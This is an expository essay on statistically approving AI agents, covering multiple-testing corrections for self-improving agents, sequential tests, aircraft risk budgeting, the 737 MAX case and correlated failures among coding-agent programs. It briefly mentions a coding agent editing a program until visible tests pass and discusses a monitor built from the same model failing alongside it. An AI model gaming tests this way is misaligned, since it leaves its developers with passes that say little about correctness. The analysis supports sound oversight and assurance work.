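Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. It needs no correction for the number of requirements because, as *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) explains, there is only one opportunity to go wrong, the final decision to approve.

The 5% is a worst case. Berger shows that the chance of wrongly approving a product comes closest to 5% when the product only just misses one standard and is almost certain to pass the others. A product that misses several standards usually has a much smaller chance of being approved.

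### Test error and doubt after ten passes

Suppose an agent must meet ten independent requirements, each with a 90% chance of holding before any testing. Each test passes 80% of agents that meet its requirement and 5% of those that do not. Once a requirement has passed its test, the probability that it holds is

(0.9 × 0.8) / (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.05) = 99.3%

and the probability that all ten hold after ten passes is 0.993^10, or about 93%. For 10,000 such agents, the expected numbers are as follows.

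| Agents | Number | Pass all ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Meet all ten requirements | 3,487 | 374 |
| Violate at least one | 6,513 | 27 |

Only 0.4% of the bad agents pass, far below Berger's limit of 5%. But 27 of the 401 approved agents are bad, so an approved agent has a 6.7% chance of not meeting at least one requirement. This is higher than the test's error rate because few good agents pass either. If, before testing, each requirement had only a 50% chance of being met, an agent that passed the same ten tests would have a 55% chance of meeting all ten requirements.

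The table also shows the disadvantage for developers, since only 0.8^10, or about 11%, of fully good agents are approved. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) likewise concludes that when every test in an online experiment must pass, the error that needs correcting is the chance of failing something good. For a good agent to have an 80% chance of passing all ten tests, each test must pass it about 98% of the time, which requires larger samples.

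*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates* mentions an easier remedy, which is to allow a larger error in each test. This would suit safety requirements poorly, because an agent that easily meets nine requirements and narrowly misses the tenth would be approved more often, and the tests are already weakest in that case.

### Trying many versions

Berger's guarantee covers one product and one decision. If a developer tests 20 bad versions, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. This is again a worst case. If each version violates one requirement and has an 80% chance of passing each of the other nine tests, it passes all ten only 0.7% of the time, and the probability that at least one of the 20 versions passes falls to about 13%.

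Agents that revise their own work can produce many versions quickly. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) gives the example of a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. The final pass is weak evidence that the program is correct, since the agent would have kept editing if the tests had failed.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the permitted error among the tests. With 20 versions and a total of 5%, each version's test is allowed a 0.25% chance of error. By the union bound, the chance of approving at least one bad version is then at most 5%, whether or not the results are independent.

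This also makes an approved version more likely to be good, provided that good versions still pass. Suppose 1 version in 20 is good and the approval process passes 80% of good versions. If it also passes 5% of bad ones, about 54% of the approved versions are bad. If it passes only 0.25% of bad ones, the figure falls to about 6%. The lower error rate requires more trials, however. According to a formula in Wu, Yin and colleagues' *Statistical Gödel Machines* (2025), about 1,800 paired trials are enough for an 80% chance of recognising an improvement of 10 percentage points at a test error of 5%, and about 2,800 are enough at 0.25%.

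A developer who does not know how many versions there will be can allow a smaller error for each successive test. Wu and colleagues suggest giving the kth test an error of 5%/[k(k + 1)], which is 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.42% for the third. The total never exceeds 5%, because each term equals 5%/k − 5%/(k + 1), so the first n terms add up to 5% − 5%/(n + 1). Failed attempts also use up their share of the 5%, and the developer cannot restart the count.

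The error Lonkar allows for the jth version is proportional to 1/j². In an example with three requirements and an improvement 10 points above the threshold, the first version needs 84,564 observations for each requirement, including calibration, and the hundredth needs 231,929. These sample sizes guarantee a high chance of acceptance under pessimistic assumptions, so a more efficient method might need fewer observations. They are still far larger than most developers could collect for each change of prompt.

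### Accepting claims separately

The Bonferroni correction is also useful for a single version when the developer wants to accept some claims and drop others, for instance by switching on only the features that pass. Each false claim could then be accepted by mistake. If ten claims are false and each is tested independently at the 5% level, the probability of accepting at least one is 40%.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and often accepts more claims. Each claim has a p-value, and a small p-value means that such favourable results would be unlikely if the claim were false. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, accepting claims until a p-value exceeds its limit. Suppose four claims have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.30. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0125 and accepts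 only the first claim. Holm's limits are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so Holm's method accepts the first three.

To see why this is safe, suppose f of the claims are false. When Holm's method first accepts a false claim, all f false claims are still on the list, so the limit at that point is at most 5%/f. The probability that any false claim has a p-value that small is at most f × 5%/f, or 5%.

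An all-or-nothing approval supports only the conclusion that every requirement meets its threshold. Simultaneous confidence bounds go further and give a limit for every quantity measured, with a 95% probability that all the limits are correct. For ten quantities, the simplest method is to calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence. A reader can then pick out any bound, including the most surprising, without weakening the guarantee.

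Lonkar's rule calculates simultaneous bounds, so it divides the permitted error among all the requirements. A rule that only had to prevent false acceptances could divide it less. A version must pass the test for every protected capability, so by Berger's argument those tests need no division. *Risk-aware product decisions* likewise divides the error only among objectives of which at least one must improve. With one primary objective and two protected capabilities, each of Lonkar's tests could use three times as much error. That would save about a fifth of the observations for the first version and 8% for the hundredth, but the developer could no longer quote each bound separately.

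### Looking at the data more than once

Dividing the error among versions does not help if a tester keeps testing one version until it passes. A system with a true failure rate of 1% passes the 299-trial test about 5% of the time. If the tester restarts the count after every failure, 14 attempts give the system about an even chance of passing. This takes only about 1,300 trials on average, because failed attempts end early. A tester who never gives up will eventually pass any system that sometimes works. Adding data to an unsuccessful test until it succeeds has the same fault.

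Sequential tests account for repeated looks at the results. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) uses one that works like a series of bets. The tester runs the new version and the current one on the same tasks, and ignores tasks on which both are right or both are wrong. The tester starts with one unit of money and, on each remaining task, stakes half of it on the new version. The money grows by half if the new version was right and shrinks by half if it was wrong. If neither version is better, the bets are fair and the average holding stays at one unit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever reaching 20 units to 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check the results after every task and accept the new version as soon as the money reaches 20 units, which takes at least eight bets.

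ZayxShawn tried the betting test on small language models that revised their own prompts, and compared it with the common rule of keeping any change that raises the score on a fixed set of test problems. With 40 test problems and no large improvement available, the common rule accepted 13 to 21 spurious changes per run, while the betting test accepted almost none.

The betting test limits the error to 5% for each version, not for the whole run, so false acceptances can still build up. ZayxShawn objects that Bonferroni requires knowing the number of tests in advance and uses up its error allowance so quickly that it misses real improvements. The shrinking series in *Statistical Gödel Machines* works for a run of any length, which resolves the first objection, but the second is harder to answer.

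### The price of avoiding every false acceptance

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared several acceptance rules on agents that answered questions or wrote code. Each agent went through 30 rounds of changes, with 200 examples for checking them. On average, 46% of the changes that the keep-if-higher rule accepted were not improvements. One rule with family-wise control accepted no changes in any run, and another accepted three across all its runs.

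That caution is unsurprising with so few examples. With 200 pairs, even a single test at 5%, using Lonkar's allowance for chance, requires an observed gain of about 17 percentage points. Any correction for 30 rounds increases the required gain.

Gao and colleagues instead limit the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably bad. Under their rule, TRUST, only 2.8% of accepted changes were not improvements. The formal guarantee was much looser, allowing up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to make the agent worse by 10 points or more. Final scores were close, with an average gain of 24.8 points for TRUST and 23.6 for the keep-if-higher rule. Most bad changes evidently did little lasting damage on these benchmarks, but a developer could not assume the same of changes to an agent's permissions or safeguards.

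Neither kind of control limits the doubt about an accepted version. If every proposed version is harmful, a rule with a family-wise error rate of 5% accepts any in at most 5% of runs, but every version it accepts is harmful. TRUST's guarantee has the same gap, because it counts the share of bad changes as zero in a run that accepts none. To work out the doubt about an accepted version, a developer also needs an estimate of how often the agent proposes good ones.

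### Testing the parts and testing the whole

What a developer tests can matter more than which correction it uses. As with manufactured goods, if 299 trials check an agent for ten types of failure and find none, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the aggregate failure rate is at most 1%. The developer could instead show that each type of failure has a rate of at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 failure-free trials per type for 95% confidence in each claim separately. With a Bonferroni correction, 95% confidence in all ten claims together takes 5,296 per type.

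There are ten separate claims, each with a limit ten times lower, so testing them takes 100 times as much work. The correction for joint confidence multiplies the work by another 1.77. In the last column of this table, the system fails 1 time in 2,000 overall, with all ten types equally common.

| Experiments, all without a failure | Total trials | Conclusion | Chance that this system passes |
|---|---|---|---|
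| One, checking for all ten types | 299 | Total at most 1% | 86% |
| Ten separate, one joint conclusion | 3,000 | Total at most 1% | 86% |
| Ten separate, 95% confidence in each | 29,950 | Each type at most 0.1% | 22% |
| Ten separate, joint 95% confidence | 52,960 | Each type at most 0.1% | 7% |

The second row covers failures that testers cannot look for in the same trials. If ten independent experiments of 300 trials each produce no failures, the combined result limits the sum of the ten failure rates to 1%, because a system with a higher sum would complete all 3,000 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. This limits only the sum, so one type of failure could account for nearly all of it.

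If a developer approves the agent only when all ten experiments succeed, 2,995 trials per type are enough to limit the test error to 5%, by Berger's argument. The developer needs the larger number if each claim has to remain valid even when other experiments fail.

Separate claims are worth the effort when some failures are more serious than others, or when different users may encounter different failures. A test of the whole must also count a trial as failed if it contains any failure, rather than rely on a good average. *SAGE* (2026) finds that rules that accept any change that improves an overall score allow permanent losses on particular tasks.

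*Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026) gives a small example of testing a whole system. The system drafts plans for connecting sensors to machinery, and a separate program releases a plan only if the written requirements settle both what the sensor measures and the sign of the measurement. An error in either counts as a failure. İşcan set the pass criterion, a 5% limit on the error rate, before building the test, and applied it once. All 83 released plans were correct, which puts the error rate below 3.5% with 95% confidence if the tasks are independent and typical.

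Outside that benchmark, 1 of 146 released plans was wrong, which is consistent with an error rate below 3.5%. But the benchmark assumed that users always answered correctly when the system asked for a missing fact. When İşcan supplied wrong answers, the system released the incorrect plan in 169 of 431 cases (39%). Testing the whole system therefore measures its error rate under the conditions of the test, and that rate can change when users behave differently.

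### When nobody can test the whole

Some failures are too rare to measure by testing. Buhl and colleagues sketched an objective of keeping the yearly probability of catastrophe below 1 in 10 million. Confirming that would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe. Lonkar warns that an average score can hide such rare events, and recommends separate hard limits for them.

Other failures are too harmful to provoke. A developer can restore an agent's earlier settings but cannot recall a payment or message the agent has already sent. Testers can run the agent in a simulated environment, but they must assume it would behave the same way with real money and real people. A limited release avoids this assumption but exposes some users to the risk.

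A direct test is also impossible if nobody can recognise every failure when it happens, or choose trials that represent future use. A security weakness, for example, may leave no trace in a trial. In all these cases the developer has to test the parts, such as how often the agent attempts a forbidden payment and how often a filter fails to stop one. Multiplying these two rates gives the rate of completed forbidden payments only if the filter works as well on the agent's real attempts as on the test cases, which can't be established by testing each part separately.

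## Aircraft certification: one risk total divided among failure conditions

Nobody can test a new airliner long enough to show that its systems cause fewer than one serious accident in ten million flight hours. By the rule of three, that would take about 30 million hours without such an accident, or more than 3,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Regulators therefore rely mainly on analysis. They began with a total risk for the aircraft and divided it into equal limits, one for each way its systems could cause a catastrophe.

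The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does so in Europe. The FAA's circular AC 25.1309-1B, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), explains how a manufacturer can show that a large aircraft's systems are safe enough. EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309, appears in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*.

Both regulators ask the manufacturer to list the aircraft's failure conditions. A failure condition, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, is a situation that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the aircraft or the people on it. The more harm a condition can do, the less often the regulators allow it to occur.

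| Severity | Typical effect | Highest allowed average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

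Each threshold limits the rate of one failure condition, not test error or doubt. That rate is the expected number of occurrences over the working lives of all aircraft of one type, divided by their total flight hours.

### Where one in a billion comes from

EASA gives the derivation of the last figure. Historically, aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and failures of the aircraft's systems accounted for about 10% of these. It seemed reasonable that new designs should do no worse, which gave a target of one serious accident from all systems in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

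(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion flight hours

EASA states openly that the hundred was "assumed, arbitrarily". The same words appear in *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an earlier version of the European guidance.

Regulators assumed a number because nobody could tell whether an aircraft met the overall target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. Suppose the team designing the landing gear calculates that it will cause a catastrophe 4 times in a billion hours. The whole aircraft is allowed 100, so whether 4 is acceptable depends on how many the flight controls, the electrical system and everything else will cause. Those teams may not finish for years, and a late change to one system could make another unacceptable. With a fixed limit for each condition, the landing gear team can check its own conditions and the regulator can judge them straight away.

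The FAA traces this method to Concorde, the supersonic airliner. In the 1960s, the British aviation authority limited the combined probability of all of Concorde's catastrophic failure conditions to 1 in 10 million per flight hour, without setting a limit for each condition. During certification, the authority found that analysing every hazard to check the combined total was "onerous and somewhat impractical". In its later general requirements, it assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each a hundredth of the total. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the figures ever since.

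EASA writes of "about" a hundred conditions, while the FAA reports that the British assumed "no more than" a hundred. Only the FAA's version guarantees the total, because if there are at most a hundred conditions and each is within its limit, the union bound keeps the combined rate within 1 in 10 million.

The risk total is also divided only among catastrophic conditions. A single hazardous condition, which may kill a few people, is allowed a rate of 1 in 10 million, the same as the total for all hundred catastrophic conditions.

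### An aircraft with 300 catastrophic conditions

Suppose an aircraft has 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit. Every condition passes, but their combined rate can be 300 catastrophes per billion flight hours (about one every 3.3 million hours), three times the original target.

The total risk could be higher, because the limit is only approximate. The FAA asks for a rate "on the order of" 1 in a billion per flight hour, and says a calculated rate of up to three times that could still qualify. If all 300 conditions had that higher rate, the aircraft would have a catastrophe about once in 1.1 million hours. That is close to the historical rate of serious accidents from all causes, which regulators used as their starting point. Systems were supposed to account for only a tenth of those accidents.

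A catastrophic condition has to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines in words as not anticipated to occur during the entire operational life of all aircraft of the type. If 1,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, a condition at its limit has about a 6% chance of ever occurring, so it is reasonable to expect that it won't. But with 100 such conditions, at least one is almost certain to occur, and the expected number of catastrophes is 6. With 300, the expected number is 18.

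Real conditions are not all at their limits. If 50 of the 300 were at the limit and the other 250 were ten times rarer, the total would be 75 in a billion, which is within the target. So an aircraft with more than a hundred conditions isn't necessarily too dangerous. But complying with the rule doesn't show that an aircraft's total is within the target, because the rule requires that "any" catastrophic failure condition be extremely improbable and places no limit on the sum of their probabilities.

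The FAA states that its numerical values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. It also warns that meeting the figure of 1 in a billion is not sufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur. Meeting the values is some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

One reason for this caution is that engineers cannot test for so low a rate. They calculate it from the failure rates of components, and the FAA acknowledges that those rates are not usually precise enough for accurate estimates.

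The FAA has kept the values because aircraft have remained acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the whole method, which combines the numbers with design rules and engineering judgement. It is much weaker evidence for the assumption of a hundred failure conditions, since aircraft could have been safe because most conditions occurred far less often than their limits allowed.

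### No single failure may be catastrophic

The most important design rule, part of the fail-safe design concept, requires engineers to assume that any single component will fail during a flight, whatever its probability of failure, and to show that the result would not be catastrophic. They usually need to combine techniques such as backup systems, physical separation, crew warnings and safety margins.

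The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure if the manufacturer cannot show that they are independent. If two pumps share a power supply, their failures may therefore count as one. The manufacturer cannot multiply the two probabilities of failure without first showing independence, and the regulator does not have to find the connection itself.

Exceptions are rare. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), which the 2024 circular replaced, allowed engineers to dismiss a single catastrophic failure only if any knowledgeable person would conclude that it simply would not occur. A service record without such a failure could support this judgement but could "never be enough" on its own. The 2024 version keeps a similar exception and forbids using probabilities to justify it.

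European regulators apply this scepticism to some pairs of failures too. Guidance on dangerous vibration in EASA's *CS-25 Amendment 24* lists combinations, such as the failure of two hydraulic systems or two electrical systems, that regulators do not normally accept as extremely improbable, whatever the calculations show.

### Adding up combinations of failures

For catastrophes that require several failures, engineers often use a fault tree, which starts with the failure condition and works down to the individual failures that could cause it. If any one of several branches could cause the condition, they add the branches' probabilities. If several failures have to happen together, they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

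Suppose an aircraft can lose a vital function in two ways during a one-hour flight. Two control channels might both fail, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Or the main pump might fail, with a probability of 1 in 2 million, when a backup valve has already failed unnoticed. The probability that the valve has already failed this way is 1 in 1,000.

| Combination | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
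| Both channels fail | 1/100,000 × 1/100,000 | 0.1 in a billion |
| Pump fails with the valve already broken | 1/2,000,000 × 1/1,000 | 0.5 in a billion |
| Either combination | Sum | 0.6 in a billion |

The condition passes. But suppose 1 in 100 of the channel failures comes from a common cause that disables both channels, such as overheating in a shared compartment. The probability of losing both is then at least 1 in 10 million, which is a hundred times the limit for the condition and uses up the original target for the entire aircraft. An engineer who overlooked the shared compartment would miss this even if every other number were correct.

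The broken valve raises a different problem because its failure can remain hidden for many flights. A hidden failure with a probability of 1 in 10 and a second failure with a probability of 1 in 100 million also have a combined probability of 1 in a billion. On one flight in ten, however, the failure of a single component would cause a catastrophe. The average over all flights would not show this, just as the average quality of a factory's output may not show a few very bad lots.

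EASA therefore added separate limits for catastrophes that need only two failures, one of which may stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding another backup is impractical. For each visible failure, the probabilities of the hidden failures that could combine with it must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. Once a hidden failure is present, the probability of the catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. The FAA now has similar rules.

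### Checking independence and the whole aircraft

Because so many calculations assume that failures are independent, the FAA asks for studies that check this. In a zonal safety analysis, engineers examine each area of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours, or for mistakes that maintenance workers could make there. In a particular risk analysis, they take an outside event, such as a fire, a bird strike or a burst tyre, and trace everything it could damage at once. In a common mode analysis, they test the independence assumed in the fault trees by looking for shared mistakes in specification, design, manufacturing and maintenance, as well as physical causes.

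The manufacturer must also bring the separate safety assessments together. The FAA considers that separate assessments may often be enough if the connections between systems are few and simple. In a more integrated aircraft, engineers need to start from what the whole aircraft has to do and work downwards. Several conditions that are individually minor or major can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. For example, the crew might cope easily with a misleading instrument or a heavy control, but not with both during a landing.

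This assessment is meant to find conditions that no single team would see, and to make sure that each condition is in the right class. It does not add up all catastrophic risks and compare the sum with one limit, as the authority originally did for Concorde. EASA has separately proposed that all critical systems follow one standard criterion for assessing specific risks at the level of the whole aircraft.

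The FAA and EASA do not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or maintenance workers, so the analysis assigns no probability to these causes of accidents. If a warning is recognisable and the required response does not cause an excessive workload, the analysis may assume that the response succeeds.

In 1988 the FAA said that its methods did not apply directly to software, because nobody could assess the number or kind of errors that remained after testing. For complex systems, regulators now rely on development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. The process is stricter when the possible consequences are more severe, but it does not produce a failure rate for the software.

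### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In each accident, a single faulty sensor activated a flight-control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

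The FAA then convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. In its October 2019 report, the panel found that the certification documents submitted to the FAA did not include an evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. The relevant information was spread across extensive, fragmented documentation, which made it difficult to judge whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance.

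The panel also found that Boeing had changed MCAS during development without consistently updating the safety assessments. Boeing had not adequately reviewed the assumptions behind the design or identified how the changes could affect the crew's workload. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

A separate report, published by the US National Transportation Safety Board in September 2019, shows why the integration step matters. Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, partly because it expected pilots to recognise and correct the resulting movement. It had tested this in a simulator but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause the activation. In the accidents, that fault also set off several warnings, which the pilots had to deal with at the same time.

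The classification determined which rules applied. A major condition is allowed to occur up to about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe does not cover it. An analysis could therefore correctly show that MCAS met the limit for its class even though the class was wrong. The sensor was also a common cause, since one fault in it both created the danger and made the pilots, who were the safeguard, less likely to respond in time.

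A stricter limit for catastrophic conditions would not have helped, because this condition was not on the catastrophic list. The case is therefore evidence about the integration step, not about the 1-in-a-billion limit. It shows that separate assessments can miss a dangerous interaction even in an industry with decades of experience and detailed rules for finding such interactions.

The panel recommended that regulators evaluate changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. The FAA revised its circular partly to carry out an instruction in the aircraft certification law that Congress passed in 2020. Manufacturers should now document certain technical details, failure modes and pilot response times more clearly.

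### Dividing a risk total for an AI system

An AI developer could easily copy the arithmetic by choosing a tolerable rate of catastrophe, assuming a number of ways it could happen, and dividing the rate among them. But the method worked in aviation because of several conditions that AI systems only partly meet.

Aviation regulators could derive the total risk, and the share that aircraft systems contributed, from accident records. AI developers can measure how often a widely used model makes common mistakes, often faster than an airline could complete as many flights, but they have no comparable record of catastrophes. A target such as the one Buhl and colleagues sketch is therefore a judgement about what society should tolerate, with no history to show that it is achievable.

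Aircraft designs also change slowly enough for experience with one to support claims about the next. The FAA accepts service history for some purposes if the manufacturer identifies the differences between the old and new systems and explains why the history still applies. An AI developer can make the same case for a filter or permission system that stays the same between releases, but doing so for the model itself is much harder. A manufacturer can replace an aircraft's fuel pump without changing the radio, but retraining a model can alter everything it does because the same parameters produce all of its behaviour.

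The figure of 1 in a billion now also applies to aircraft other than those it was developed for. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that EASA uses it for catastrophic failures in one category of new vertical take-off aircraft. Those aircraft have little service history of their own, but they at least contain many familiar kinds of parts, such as motors, wiring and bearings.

The largest gap between aircraft and AI systems is probably in component failure rates. A bearing wears out at a rate that engineers can measure on other bearings. An AI model's mistakes are more like the design and software errors that regulators decline to quantify, since every copy of the model has them and the same input can trigger them each time. A developer can test how often a filter misses harmful requests, but attackers will look for the requests it misses. Aviation largely avoids this problem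 because the FAA's definition of external events includes lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage and similar intentional acts. The same exclusion would leave out much of the risk from an AI system that people may deliberately misuse.

The list of failure conditions is also less certain for a general-purpose AI model than for an aircraft. Engineers can examine each function of an aircraft and ask what would happen if it stopped or went wrong. An AI agent that only issues refunds has a similarly short list of functions, but a general-purpose model does not. A developer who assumed a hundred catastrophic conditions for such a model would have even less basis for the number than the British had.

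The design rules transfer to AI better than the probabilities do. A developer can assume that the model will at some point attempt the worst action its permissions allow, and design the deployment so that this attempt alone cannot cause a catastrophe. This doesn't require estimating how often the model misbehaves. The developer can also follow the FAA in treating two safeguards as one until there is evidence that they are independent. A model and a monitor built from the same model would initially count as one safeguard. Experiments on AI-written programs suggest how much assurance approval from both provides when their mistakes may coincide.

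When there is not enough data to validate an analysis of new technology, the FAA says the manufacturer should build extra caution into the analysis or the design, and may relax it later if experience in service supports this. For aircraft, that might mean inspecting a new component more often than the calculations require, then lengthening the interval. The developer of an AI agent might similarly set low spending limits and require human approval for irreversible actions, then loosen these restrictions only for the kinds of work on which the agent has built up a record.

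## AI-written programs that passed the same acceptance tests

A monitor adds little protection if it fails on the same occasions as the model it monitors. Software engineers faced this problem long before AI, in N-version programming. Several teams separately write a program from the same specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on 1 input in 1,000 and the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together on 1 input in a million.

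John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence with student programmers in the 1980s. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students.

### The experiment with coding agents

Each program has to decide whether radar readings justify launching an interceptor against a missile. It checks fifteen conditions, such as whether three radar points fit inside a circle of a given size, and combines the results into one decision. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to 69 configurations of agent, model and programming language, and each configuration wrote one program. The configurations covered five agents, 23 models (including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) and three languages.

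A program entered the main campaign only if it passed all 200 random acceptance cases, and 48 programs did. Of the other 21 configurations, 12 never produced the required program, five produced programs that crashed, and only four produced programs that gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs then ran on the same million random inputs, and their results were compared with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 results, most of them from intermediate steps, differed from the reference.

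| Failures in a million inputs | Programs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| 10 to 99 | 2 |
| 100 to 999 | 18 |
| 10,469 | 1 |

The programs failed on an average of 387 inputs each, or about 1 in 2,600. The worst program accounted for more than half of all the failures.

By the rule of three, 200 passes support a claim, at 95% confidence, that a program fails at most about 1.5% of the time. All 48 programs were within this limit. The worst failed on 1.05% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 1/38 of the limit.

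But the acceptance cases could not separate the faultless programs from the faulty ones. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million, as most of the faulty ones did, passes 200 random cases 92% of the time. The worst program had a 12% chance of passing. Of the 48 admitted programs, 21 (44%) failed at least once in the campaign, so an approver who took a pass to mean that a program had no faults would have been wrong about those 21. Taking a pass to mean that a program fails at most 1 time in 1,000 would have been wrong for only one program.

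### The failures that programs shared

Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, this would have happened on about 115 inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count is 29 standard deviations above that average, so chance cannot explain it.

The published figures also imply that 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Sixteen of them failed on no other inputs. The remaining ten coincident failures came from one other pair of programs.

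Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every possible group of three programs, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Voting removed every failure that only one program made, including about 10,000 from the worst program. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of groups.

Voting made the system three times as reliable. If failures had been independent, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures in a million inputs, and voting would have made the system more than 1,000 times as reliable. In 31% of the groups, at least two members belonged to the 18, and those groups still failed 419 times.

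The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can often contain them. If the points lie almost in a straight line, the circle through them is very large, even though a circle just wide enough to span the two outer points would contain all three.

Agents made this mistake in every language. When Ron and colleagues compared faulty programs written in different languages, 55% of the pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The share was also 55% for pairs from different agents, but 65% for pairs from the same agent. None of the 11 admitted programs from Codex, OpenAI's agent, failed. Choosing Codex would have helped more than voting across agents, but a developer without the reference program could not have known this.

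These results come from one small specification and one program per configuration, so another run would probably give different counts. The models may also have learned the same wrong formula from overlapping training data, and changing the programming language would not remove that common cause.

### Comparison with the 1986 experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported on 27 programs that students at two universities wrote for the same task. Knight and Leveson used 200 acceptance cases for each program and a million test inputs.

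| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the acceptance cases | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed afterwards | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Expected number of such inputs under independence | About 126 | About 115 |
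| Most programs to fail on one input | 8 | 18 |

The students' failures were further from independence than the agents' by the statistical test, at 100 standard deviations. But the test counts only the inputs on which programs fail together, not how many programs fail on each. The students' programs failed together in small, scattered groups, whereas more than a third of the agents' programs failed on the same inputs. Voting therefore improved reliability more for the students' programs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, although some groups were worse than some single programs.

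The two experiments also differ on what caused the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson attributed them to misunderstandings of geometry and computer arithmetic, not to the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. For instance, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives different answers in borderline cases when precision is limited. Ron and colleagues attribute most errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits some of the rarer failures, where the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle, but the mistake about circles looks like a misunderstanding of geometry.

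### Why dependence can help and hurt

Suppose one deployment relies on three claims, each with a 10% chance of being false, and another uses three filters, each of which misses 10% of harmful requests. The same arithmetic applies to both if a claim "fails" when it is false and a filter "fails" when it misses a request.

| Relation between the failures | None fail | One fails | Two fail | All three fail |
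|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Half of each item's failures have a common cause | 80.8% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| All failures have a common cause | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

As in the earlier example of 20 claims, a common cause of error raises the chance that all the claims are true, here from 73% to as much as 90%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer deployments. It also raises the chance that all three are false, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

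If any one filter can stop a request, a common cause of failure can only let more harmful requests through. When three filters each miss 10% of harmful requests, an average of 1 in 1,000 gets past all three if they fail independently, 50 if they share half their failures, and 100 if they share all of them. A common cause also makes a majority vote less reliable. The chance that at least two of the three filters fail is 2.8% if they fail independently and 10% if they share all their failures.

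The results for the coding agents show both effects. On about 11,460 inputs, at least one of the 48 programs failed, compared with the 18,480 inputs expected if the programs had failed independently. Because their failures overlapped, all the programs were right together more often than expected, but voting lost much of its benefit.

An approver who does not know how claims or safeguards depend on each other therefore cannot rely on one assumption being cautious for both. Assuming independence usually understates the chance that every claim on a list is true, but it overstates how much protection backups provide, often by a large factor.

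### Inputs that are hard for every version

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explain how programs written by developers who never communicate can still fail on the same inputs. Of all the programs that developers might write for a task, a share θ(x) fails on input x, and this share is high for hard inputs.

A randomly chosen program fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average difficulty. Two programs that developers wrote separately both fail on a given input x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

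P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

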